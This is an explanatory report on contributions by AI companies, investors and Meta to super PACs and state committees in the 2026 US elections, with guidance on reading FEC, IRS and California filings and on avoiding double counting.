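# AI companies' contributions to super PACs in the 2026 US elections

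## Where political money is reported and how to read a filing

Before the November 2026 US elections, AI companies, the investment firms behind them and some of the people who run both put large sums into political groups to influence how the government regulates AI. As Massoglia recounts in *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025), Republicans in Congress tried and failed in 2025 to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI. Industry figures also announced Leading the Future, a network of political groups that expected to raise $100 million. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, backs a rival network, Public First, that favours stricter rules.

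Anyone can look up much of this money for free at the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that receives and publishes reports on money in federal elections. The rest goes to groups that report elsewhere or never name their donors. Even the federal records are easy to add up wrongly, and some published totals count the same dollars twice.

### Super PACs and who may fund them

A political action committee, or PAC, raises and spends money on elections. A super PAC is a PAC that gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate with them. It pays for its own messages for or against them, which election law calls independent expenditures. On that condition it may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. (A hybrid PAC keeps two accounts, one of which works like a super PAC.)

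Companies can give unlimited amounts to super PACs because of two 2010 court decisions. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not ban companies from spending their own money on independent political messages. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court then struck down the limits on contributions to groups that only spend independently. The Congressional Research Service treats an appeals court ruling as the legal basis for super PACs in *Campaign Finance Law* (2018).

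Foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations still may not give to super PACs. The ban on foreign nationals also covers state and local elections, and FEC rules forbid anyone to give in another person's name. The contractor ban applies only to the company. Separate FEC guidance explains that individuals at a contractor may still give their own money, so an AI company that sells to the government may be barred from giving to super PACs while its chief executive can give any amount.

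A PAC that carries a company's name is usually a "separate segregated fund". The FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)* describes this as a committee that a company sets up and runs, but that may ask only people connected with the company for money. The money it gives out is therefore mostly the personal money of staff rather than the company's.

### Three places the money can go

An AI company can give political money to a federal super PAC, a nonfederal PAC or a nonprofit, and how much the public learns about the contribution varies widely among the three.

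Federal super PACs register with the FEC and file regular public reports (Congressional Research Service, *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns*). The reports list large donors by name, with the date and amount of each contribution.

A nonfederal PAC works on state and local elections and reports mainly to state agencies or to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Donors' names are often public, but they are scattered because every state runs its own system. Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a well-known tracker of tech money covers only federal elections because reconciling fifty systems is too much work for one researcher. Meta chose nonfederal PACs, so a search of FEC records alone will miss much of its money.

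Political donations are least visible when they go to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, a "social welfare" organisation that may do some political work and generally need not publicly disclose its donors. Anthropic gave to a nonprofit. Spending by groups that keep their donors secret reached $1.9 billion in the 2024 election, by Massoglia's count. Such a nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, whose report will then name the nonprofit as the donor, and the public normally can't trace the money any further. If a nonprofit runs television or radio ads that mention a candidate shortly before a vote without saying how to vote, it must report them to the FEC within 24 hours, but it has to name only the donors who gave specifically to pay for those ads, according to Citation Needed.

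### How to read a super PAC's filing

A reader can start with the committee's FEC number, because names don't reliably show which committees are connected. Think Big and American Mission, for example, both belong to Leading the Future. White's listing in the tracker *Tech Influence Watch* gives their numbers as C00923417 and C00916692, respectively.

A reader who has the committee's number can look up its itemised receipts, which PACs report on Schedule A of Form 3X. Committees often correct their reports, so only the latest version of each one counts. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a second tracker of AI money, which replaces old versions automatically. Anyone working by hand has to check for newer versions.

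Plenty of receipts are not donations. The FEC's *About receipts data* gives the line numbers that separate them:

- Line 11(a)(i) holds contributions from individuals and from "persons other than political committees", a phrase that takes in companies. Corporate and personal gifts sit side by side here.
- Lines 11(b) and 11(c) hold contributions from parties and from other political committees.
- Line 12 holds transfers, and lines 13 and 14 hold loans and loan repayments.
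- Lines 15 and 16 hold money coming back, such as a refund of a contribution the committee had itself made.
- Line 17 holds other receipts, including bank interest.

A group holding tens of millions of dollars can earn a fair amount of interest, none of which came from an AI company. Refunds to donors appear on the spending side of the report, so a reader has to find them there and subtract them. Citation Needed also found gifts of cryptocurrency that committees had reported two or even three times. The FEC cancels each duplicate with a matching disbursement, which leaves the receipts figure too high.

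A reader adding up a filing should also leave out memo entries. The FEC's *Check the Box to Report Memo Entries* (2016) describes these as entries that give supplementary or explanatory information and whose amounts do not count towards the line's total. A ticked box marks them on the form, but it is easy to overlook when summing a column copied into a spreadsheet.

### Gifts from firms that are partnerships

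Memo entries matter for AI money because of a rule about limited liability companies (LLCs), a common legal form for investment firms. The FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions* explains that election law treats an LLC's gift according to how the LLC chooses to be taxed. If the LLC files its taxes as a corporation, or has publicly traded shares, the gift counts as coming from the LLC itself. If it files as a partnership, or makes no choice, the gift counts as coming from both the LLC and its members, divided among the members by their shares of the profits unless they agree on another split. If an LLC has a single human owner and no corporate tax status, the gift counts as coming from the owner alone.

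A partnership's contribution to a super PAC appears on several lines of the filing. Under FEC guidance, the PAC enters the full amount on line 11(a)(i) and lists each partner's share beneath it as a memo entry, so that the shares do not inflate the committee's cash. Adding the shares to the full amount counts the money twice, as some published totals did with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

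For some time, it was unclear whether the rule applied to super PACs. According to the LobbyComply Blog, FEC commissioners in earlier cases could not agree on how the 2010 court decisions affected the LLC reporting rules. A majority later decided that a super PAC must find out whether an LLC's contribution needs to be split, but the FEC fined nobody in that case, as the law firm Nossaman explains in *Donors and Super PACs Beware*.

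The rule still depends heavily on the donor's honesty. The committee is responsible for reporting correctly, but it is unlikely to know the structure and tax status of a company that sends it money, according to a statement in one FEC case. The law requires only "best efforts" from the committee. In April 2025 the agency published a sample form, described in the FEC's *Commission adopts sample donor response form for contributions by LLCs* (2025), and a committee that lacks the information meets its obligation by asking the donor to fill it in. An LLC gift with no memo entries under it may therefore mean either that the firm files as a corporation or that nobody answered the committee's request.

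### Transfers, and whose money it was

White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* describes clusters of committees that share donors and staff and pass funds among themselves before a partisan committee spends them. Each committee reports the money it receives as a receipt, so counting the new money in a network means excluding what its members received from one another, usually by checking lines 11(c) and 12 for the names of other members. Gifts from nonprofits also need checking, since they can appear on line 11(a)(i) among those from companies.

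In a hypothetical case, an investment firm with two equal partners, taxed as a partnership, gives $10 million to a super PAC. The super PAC's filing lists $10 million from the firm and a $5 million memo entry for each partner. The super PAC also earns $100,000 in interest and sends $4 million to a sister super PAC, which reports receiving it. Adding every receipt listed in both filings gives $24.1 million, but only $10 million of that is new money.

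Adding published headline figures together can also count the same money more than once. In October 2026, White's tracker, which covers cryptocurrency firms as well as AI, listed $526.6 million in industry contributions, $352.2 million held by committees and $182.6 million spent on federal elections. According to a note beside the figures, they show the same money at three stages and should not be added together.

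The remaining entries are real donors, and each must be classified as a company, an executive or investor, or an ordinary employee. A company's gift is listed under the company's name, while a person's gift is listed with an employer and occupation. Transformer matches those employer names, including common variations, to AI companies. This works well for staff but less well for the very rich, who may list a family office or a foundation, and it can miss a spouse entirely. An executive's personal gift is also not the company's money, even when both want the same thing from Congress, so a total that combines them doesn't show what the company itself decided to do.

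### The reporting calendar

The last detail to record is the date each report runs to, because a total without a date is of little use in an election year. In 2026, PACs could choose to file quarterly or monthly. The table gives the dates for quarterly filers, taken from the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*.

| Report | Period covered | Due |
|---|---|---|
| April quarterly | 1 January to 31 March | 15 April 2026 |
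| July quarterly | 1 April to 30 June | 15 July 2026 |
| October quarterly | 1 July to 30 September | 15 October 2026 |
| Pre-general | 1 to 14 October | 22 October 2026 |
| Post-general | 15 October to 23 November | 3 December 2026 |
| Year-end | 24 November to 31 December | 31 January 2027 |

Monthly filers report by the 20th of the following month until the general election, when pre- and post-general reports replace the November and December ones. They then file a year-end report, as quarterly filers do (FEC's *General election report notice for monthly filing PACs and parties (2026)*). Quarterly filers can skip the pre-general report if they have no election activity to declare for the fortnight it covers. Their post-general report then starts from 1 October, because each period begins the day after the last report closed.

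Every PAC, active or not, had to file a post-general report by 3 December 2026, according to the FEC's *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)*. The report covers the last three weeks of the campaign and nearly three weeks after it, so any total from before December leaves out donations from those final weeks of the campaign. Donations made after 23 November will not appear until the end of January.

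Spending is disclosed much sooner than donations. Committees must report independent expenditures within 24 or 48 hours, so a super PAC can appear to have spent more than it raised. Some groups seem to exploit this gap. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, accused a new super PAC of timing its activity so that voters in three states would not learn who its donors were before the primaries, according to NOTUS's *Watchdog Files Federal Complaint Over Liberal-Backing Super PAC With Republican Ties*. The group had spent more than $2 million and had no stated connection with AI. The watchdog conceded that the timing itself did not explicitly break the law.

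### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC has six seats and needs four commissioners to act. It has had fewer than four since the spring of 2025, after President Trump fired one Democratic commissioner and two Republicans resigned. A third Republican left that autumn, leaving two Democrats. On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote, Greenwood reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). On the morning of 7 December the agency still had only two members, but the full Senate was due to vote that evening and was likely to confirm the nominees, according to Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026).

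Throughout the 2026 campaign, the FEC could not hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions, and more than 300 cases piled up. Roughly a third of them are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Campaign finance law stayed in force, and Garrett (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, notes that a restored commission may still enforce it and that the Justice Department's criminal powers were not affected.

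This affects people reading filings less than it might seem, because staff kept publishing reports and flagging missing data and excessive contributions. But a committee that left out an LLC's owners or filed late faced little risk of action by the agency in the meantime, so a gap in a 2026 report deserves more suspicion than usual.

### Who counts as an AI company

People who follow every step above can still reach different totals, because there is no official list of AI companies. Citation Needed counts firms that build or deploy AI models, firms that supply data centres, and funds that substantially back either. Its list includes Google and Oracle. In July 2026, its *Companies* page showed $199 million from 18 AI companies under that definition.

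The total depends just as much on which recipients are counted. Citation Needed's companion page, *Beneficiaries*, traced $207 million from the AI industry to 851 federal recipients. That sum includes $42 million for Donald Trump and $23.8 million for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Together they make up nearly a third of the total, and neither is a group devoted to AI policy. Individual donors can change the total even more. White's list of the largest crypto and AI donors put Elon Musk at $85.2 million and the financier Jeff Yass at $83.8 million, each more than four times Anthropic's $20 million.

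Other counts start from the committees that received the money. The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by an advocacy group hostile to the industry, used both FEC and IRS data and counted 17 PACs that had raised over $237 million by 12 June. CNBC, in an article that the Office of Rep. Lieu republished as *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), put the total for the two largest groups alone at more than $200 million. The groups supplied that figure themselves, and it may include pledges or money that no federal filing covers.

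Estimates of spending differed much less that summer. CNBC found at least $44 million by the end of June, and WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported a count of $43.3 million from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. There is less room for disagreement about independent expenditures on congressional races because groups report each one to the FEC within days and name the candidate.

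Whether to include Andreessen Horowitz affects the company total more than any other choice. The firm invests in AI and cryptocurrency and builds no leading models, yet it accounted for 47 per cent of Citation Needed's $199 million total. The other 17 companies accounted for about $105 million.

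## Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity and the Leading the Future super PAC

About half of the political money that Citation Needed attributes to Andreessen Horowitz went to Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs in the 2026 elections. Fortune (2025) reported that the firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, backed the network's launch in August 2025. The network planned to support AI-friendly candidates of both parties in state and national races, and to oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back.

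The network's main policy goal is federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same matter. The network calls this a "national regulatory framework for AI", a phrase NOTUS (2026) describes as an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing AI laws. The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, present the goal as a matter of economic growth and national security. The disagreement is largely over what would replace the state laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in the critical account *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, say the network backed pre-emption without an equivalent federal standard.

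### The lead PAC and its affiliates

The lead committee, also called Leading the Future, registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025 under the number C00916114. It collects nearly all the donations and passes on much of the money. By early June 2026 it had reported no independent expenditures of its own, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

Two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, buy most of the ads. Their mission statements are nearly identical except for the party. Each says it backs candidates with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and opposes those without one. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the structure as explicitly modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which shares a strategist with Leading the Future.

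A third affiliate, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres and began running ads only in mid-October 2026. The network also has a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation. The nonprofit pays lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry, according to a Wired report cited in *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC in May.

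### Who gave the money

Four people account for $75 million of the $75.85 million in donations that the network's super PACs have itemised. The dates and amounts below come from Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the lead PAC in 2025, and from Citation Needed and the complaint for the rest.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, attributed to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each) | Leading the Future | $25 million |
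| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna ($12.5 million each) | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 |
| By 31 December 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each) | Leading the Future | $25 million |

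Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, is the only company on the lead PAC's donor list that builds AI products. It gave roughly one dollar of every $750 that the lead PAC received from donors. The filing lists it as "Perplex AI Inc.", so a search for "Perplexity" may miss it.

Conway is a venture capitalist who founded the firm SV Angel. Lonsdale Enterprises appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. In October 2026 Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said Conway regretted giving the network any money, as Hashim and Irwin noted.

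### $75 million or $125 million?

Counting only gifts to the lead PAC, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million, the Brockmans $25 million and Perplexity $100,000, for a total of $75.1 million. Transformer reports total receipts of $75.54 million to 31 March 2026. Most of the difference is probably bank interest, since the PAC had already earned $210,579 in interest by the end of 2025.

The Campaign Legal Center's total is much higher, at $125.1 million. Its complaint lists the same gifts plus $50 million from a16z Capital Management LLC, the legal entity through which Andreessen Horowitz gave. Koltai (2026) also puts the total at $125 million in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation, and names both the firm and its founders among the sources of the money.

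Leading the Future's filing shows that adding Marc Andreessen's and Ben Horowitz's contributions to their firm's counts the same money twice. The filing lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz on 22 August 2025 with the note "see attribution below". The next page lists $12.5 million for each of the two partners on the same date, marked "partnership attribution". That page's subtotal excludes the partners' amounts and is $100,000, which is Perplexity's gift. Total contributions for the period were $50.1 million, and they would have been $25 million higher if the partners had given separately from the firm.

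That filing stops at the end of 2025, but the lead PAC's total receipts through March, which include the February gifts, are too low for the firm to have given $50 million and its partners another $50 million. With both contributions, the committee would have had to report at least $125.1 million, about $50 million more than it did.

It is defensible to call the $50 million either company money or personal money, because a partnership's gift legally counts as coming from both the partnership and its partners. Citation Needed lists it under the firm and Transformer lists it under the two men. Each counts it once, and adding the two entries together would double-count it. NOTUS described the 2025 gifts as personal, but the filing shows that the $25 million came from the firm.

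The same problem could affect later estimates. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026) put giving by AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million. Before quoting that figure, it is worth checking whether it includes the firm's $50 million as well as the partners'.

### The network's own claims

According to NOTUS, the network said in January 2026 that its super PACs and nonprofits had together raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. This figure matches the complaint's total only by coincidence. Andreessen and Horowitz had not yet made their February gifts, so counting the firm and its partners twice would have produced only about $76 million for the whole network.

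Federal filings for 2025 show just under $51 million in donations to the three super PACs then operating. That leaves about $74 million of the network's claim unexplained, though some of it may have been pledges. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman later told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million.

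The network said it had entered 2026 with $70 million in cash, but its super PACs reported a combined $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Pledges can't explain the difference, because the network was describing cash in hand. If the network's figure was accurate, about $20 million was held by Build American AI or other groups that don't report to the FEC.

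By April the network claimed $140 million. That was only $15 million more than in January, even though Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million in the meantime. The January total may therefore have already included at least part of their second gift.

### Following the money out

Leading the Future sent Think Big and American Mission $5 million each on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million each on 24 February 2026. Koltai found that by the beginning of November, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to each of the two groups.

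Some of the rest went to groups outside the federal system. The lead PAC's 2025 filing lists a $500,000 donation to the nonprofit Build American AI on 9 October. The filing doesn't support a figure of $5 million, which is how NOTUS's account could be read. According to the Campaign Legal Center, Florida records show Leading the Future as the only donor to American Mission Florida, a state committee that backed the Republican Byron Donalds for governor.

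None of these transfers is new money, but a published total seems to include at least one of them. Citation Needed gives $80.8 million as the combined amount raised by the network, including $5.5 million for Think Big. Think Big reported the same $5.5 million for 2025, of which $5 million came from the lead PAC and $500,000 from Conway. Without the transfer, the combined total is $75.85 million.

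The total had not changed by the end of September 2026. The lead PAC's October filing showed no new donations for the third quarter, and Building the Future reported none, according to Hashim and Irwin. They noted that Building the Future must have received money soon afterwards, because it spent $400,000 in October on a Senate race in South Carolina. Any donations from the last weeks of the campaign would appear in later reports.

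### The two Delaware companies

The Campaign Legal Center's complaint mainly concerns whom the super PACs paid. By the Center's count, Think Big had spent $6.7 million by the end of April 2026 and paid 96.8 per cent of it to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had spent $4.4 million and paid 94.4 per cent of it to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or, as far as the watchdog could tell, any client outside the network. The two super PACs between them reported paying the companies for polling, television ads, direct mail, text messages and banking fees. The watchdog argues that the companies are fronts that hide the businesses doing the work.

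Political committees must report whom they pay, but they don't normally have to list their vendors' own suppliers. That exception comes from a 1983 FEC opinion requested by Walter Mondale's campaign. It concerned a vendor that was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The complaint argues that the two Delaware companies don't fit that description and that the super PACs should therefore have named the companies' suppliers too.

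The FEC has acted on this kind of arrangement before, when it settled with Woody Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign. Jenkins had used a media firm to conceal payments to a phone-bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke. Suppliers' names can also help expose illegal coordination, for instance when a super PAC and a candidate hire the same consultant.

The case against Think Big and American Mission is weaker than that one, because nobody has shown who ran the two companies or where the money went next. The complaint calls some of its evidence circumstantial. The law is also contested. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, arguing that a committee has to name a vendor's suppliers only when the vendor is merely a conduit. Without a quorum, the FEC could not open an investigation into the new complaint.

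The payments continued, and by late October the network had put more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### What the ads talked about

Koltai studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns from the midterms and found that ads by Leading the Future's affiliates and their rivals often did not mention AI.

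The ads appealed to each party's voters on familiar grounds. Leading the Future funded both Think Big's ads promoting Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission's ads calling Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Super PACs funded by Public First Action, the nonprofit in the rival network that Anthropic backs, also ran ads that seemed to support or criticise Trump depending on the audience.

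Koltai notes that polls show voters in both parties distrust AI, which would give either side a reason to talk about other issues. Talking about other issues also makes the election results a poor guide to what voters think of AI policy.

### The Bores race and the November results

The network's super PACs spent $37.6 million on independent expenditures in 50 races, by Citation Needed's count. Half of it supported Republicans and 28 per cent supported Democrats. The network spent nearly all the rest, $8.2 million, opposing Alex Bores, and spent nothing opposing Republicans.

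Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Estimates of how much Public First spent to help him vary. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, which would make Public First's share about $13 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put that share at about $15 million.

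Bores, whom Leading the Future had opposed, lost in June to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

Other large sums included $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson in an Illinois House race and $1.2 million for Julia Letlow in Louisiana's Senate race. McAdams, Ritchie Torres in New York and Melissa Bean in Illinois each got about $1.1 million in support.

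The network was much more cautious after the primaries. Stan reported that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Another possible explanation is that Leading the Future, which copied Fairshake's structure, also copied a tactic used by cryptocurrency super PACs. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how those groups back likely winners to reward loyalty and improve their win rates. But Leading the Future also gave $200,000 of support to Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which is hard to explain as a reward for opposing regulation.

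Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in November went to Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future spent $5.2 million supporting her, by Citation Needed's count, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

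Stan reported that Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank. Shortly before the vote, The Intercept had put the network's cash at $34 million. Stan's figure may cover only the lead PAC, whose receipts and payments imply a balance of roughly $24 million.

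## Meta's California and national PACs

Meta put at least $70 million into political groups before the 2026 elections, nearly as much as Leading the Future's super PACs raised from all their donors. Meta's money went to nonfederal PACs, so it doesn't appear in FEC receipts.

Published totals can also miss Meta's money. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (August 2026) reported that AI-focused PACs had raised $107 million, a figure from White's tracker. Despite the article's title, that figure covers only federal races and leaves out Meta's committees.

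### Who runs the committees and what Meta wants

In August 2025, Meta announced a California super PAC called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California, or META California. It supports candidates for state office from any party. Two Meta policy executives, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, were likely to lead it, according to a Politico report cited in Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC*. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that state regulation could "stifle innovation" and "block AI progress".

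The American Technology Excellence Project followed in September 2025 and supports state candidates across the country. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* named its managers as Brian Baker, a longtime Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. Meta gave the group the aims of defending US technology companies, promoting progress in AI, and putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. A spokesperson told Axios that states had introduced 1,100 technology proposals that year, and that poorly written ones could hurt the US in its race with China.

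Like the other two, the aim about parents fits Meta's commercial interests. On its political engagement page, Meta calls for laws that would make app stores check users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Such laws would put much of the work on Apple and Google, which run the main app stores.

Leading the Future wants Congress to override state AI laws, while Meta's committees try to influence who is elected to the legislatures that write them. Axios suggested that Meta's approach could be harder, because state legislatures pass bills much more easily than Congress does.

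### Where the committees file

Meta's page describes its committees as Section 527 organisations, a tax category for political groups, and Axios also called the national one a "nonfederal PAC". They are not super PACs in the federal sense, although news reports usually call them that.

Groups in this category must normally report their donors and spending to the IRS on Form 8872. A group that works only on state or local elections can skip the form if it already files regular public reports with a state, as ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* explains. ProPublica, a news organisation, runs a searchable database of the IRS filings.

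META California's records are in the California Secretary of State's campaign finance database, while the national American Technology Excellence Project files with the IRS. ProPublica lists $46 million from Meta over two years to groups in the IRS data. That total could include the $45 million Meta gave the national group, but not also the $20 million it gave the California one, so readers have to check both databases.

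IRS reports can also arrive late. In odd-numbered years a group may file only twice, and Meta's September 2025 payment to the national group drew news coverage only around the start of February 2026. The national group may also have to report the same money again to agencies in the states where it spends it.

### How much Meta gave

When it launched each PAC, Meta promised only "tens of millions" of dollars. The filings support the $65 million total that Politico and the New York Times reported in early 2026. Meta transferred $20 million to META California in July 2025, a month before it announced the committee, according to *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), a CalMatters analysis republished by Route Fifty. It paid the American Technology Excellence Project $45 million in late September, according to TechStory, citing IRS filings obtained by Politico.

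Some summaries of those reports are misleading. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) can be read as saying that all $65 million was for California candidates, but the national group can spend its $45 million in any state.

The New York Times reported that Meta spread the $65 million across four groups, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. The other two are the Forge the Future Project, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats. Each received $2.75 million between January and March 2026, according to ProPublica's IRS database pages *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow*.

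That $5.5 million almost certainly came from the American Technology Excellence Project. ProPublica lists the national group as giving about $6 million to other political organisations, which matches $5.5 million after rounding. If Meta had paid the two groups directly, its total in the IRS data would be above $50 million, not $46 million. The $5.5 million is therefore a transfer already counted in the $65 million.

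The $65 million excludes the $5 million that Meta gave in 2025 to a committee called California Leads. Including it brings Meta's total to $70 million. Google also gave the committee $5 million that year, and Ron Conway's firm, SV Angel, funds it too.

| Group | Reports to | Received | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| META California | California | $20 million, July 2025 | Meta |
| American Technology Excellence Project | IRS | $45 million, September 2025 | Meta |
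| California Leads | California | $5 million, 2025 | Meta (Google gave the same) |
| Forge the Future Project | IRS | $2.75 million, January to March 2026 | Probably the American Technology Excellence Project |
| Making Our Tomorrow | IRS | $2.75 million, January to March 2026 | Probably the American Technology Excellence Project |

Meta's total by November 2026 is probably higher. California Leads had a little over $9.5 million in cash at the end of 2025 and went on to spend $17 million on the elections, so its donors must have added roughly $7 million during 2026, some of it probably from Meta. Meta also made smaller gifts in August 2025, including $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 state legislators from both parties.

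Common Dreams wrote that Meta was planning to spend $65 million on the midterms, but a committee can keep money it doesn't spend. By the end of March 2026, after the primaries in Texas and Illinois, Forge the Future Project had spent $1.36 million and Making Our Tomorrow had spent $694,332.

### What does appear at the FEC

Meta has a federal committee called Meta PAC, which it set up in 2011 as Facebook, Inc. PAC. Companies may not give to federal candidates, so Meta PAC gives candidates money contributed by employees. It reports to the FEC every month.

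Searching the FEC's records for Meta will therefore turn up this committee and personal donations from people who list Meta as their employer. Neither is company money, so neither belongs in the $70 million. Meta says that the political preferences of its executives and staff don't influence what the company or Meta PAC gives. Twice a year, it also publishes its corporate contributions to candidates and 527 groups, which readers can compare with the state and IRS records.

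### Tracing a payment to an Assembly race

David Penaloza's campaign for California's 68th Assembly District shows how Meta's money can reach a race without Meta's name on it. The state's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), publishes the top donors to large committees formed to support or oppose one candidate. These steps use the list that the FPPC (2026) updated on 18 November:

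1. Find the committee supporting the candidate. Penaloza's is called Focused on Affordability, and its state number is 1490411. The list shows four donors who gave it $1,145,950 between them. Meta is not one of them.
2. Look at who funds those donors. California Leads gave $100,000, and the FPPC names Meta and Google as its top donors.
3. Look up California Leads in the Secretary of State's database to see what it received. Meta's $5 million from 2025 is the start of the trail.

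The $100,000 came from money California Leads had already raised, so it should not be added to Meta's total. Meta's exact share of it cannot be determined because California Leads pools its donors' money. If Meta and Google had each supplied half, Meta's share would be $50,000.

Meta's money may also have reached the same committee through the California Medical Association's independent expenditure committee, which gave it $75,000. The FPPC lists Meta as one of the medical association committee's top donors too. The medical association's committee gave another $100,000 to South Bay Teachers and Health Care Providers, a group that supported Sara Deen in the 66th Assembly District and whose name doesn't suggest a connection to Meta.

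The FPPC's lists cover only committees that raised at least $1 million. They include ballot measures, where META California appears under its own name. It gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond to fund affordable housing and homes for veterans.

### How the candidates fared

California Leads spent its $17 million backing moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Grow California, a similar committee funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. Their combined spending made up 30 per cent of all independent expenditures on the state's legislative races.

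Johnson and Kimelman (2026) reported in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that spending on Assembly and Senate races had passed $128 million by 29 October, up from $74.2 million in 2022. Technology interests supplied at least a fifth of the money that outside groups received for those races.

In the 67th Assembly District, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties, the labour leader Ada Briceño had the state Democratic Party's endorsement and was well ahead of Mark Pulido, a city council member, in her campaign's own polling. Between 9 April and the primary on 2 June, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat in November.

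Briceño told Wolffe that the money was the reason he got through. That is plausible, since outside groups supporting her spent only $500,000, but a campaign's internal polls are weak evidence of who would otherwise have won. Meta was also only one of several large donors.

Across California, at least nine Democrats with business backing won seats, as did almost all the candidates favoured by the new technology-funded committees. The winners included Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city council member supported by a Meta-funded committee, according to *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026).

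The industry did worse elsewhere on the ballot. KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* found that most of the candidates preferred by technology donors fell short in June. One reason may be the size of the races. *The astroturf network goes statewide*, by the Phoenix Project, a group critical of the industry's political spending, notes that $1 million has little effect in a campaign for governor but can matter a great deal in a local one. It also argues that technology-funded groups did well locally by choosing candidates with deep roots in their communities and hiding the link to the industry.

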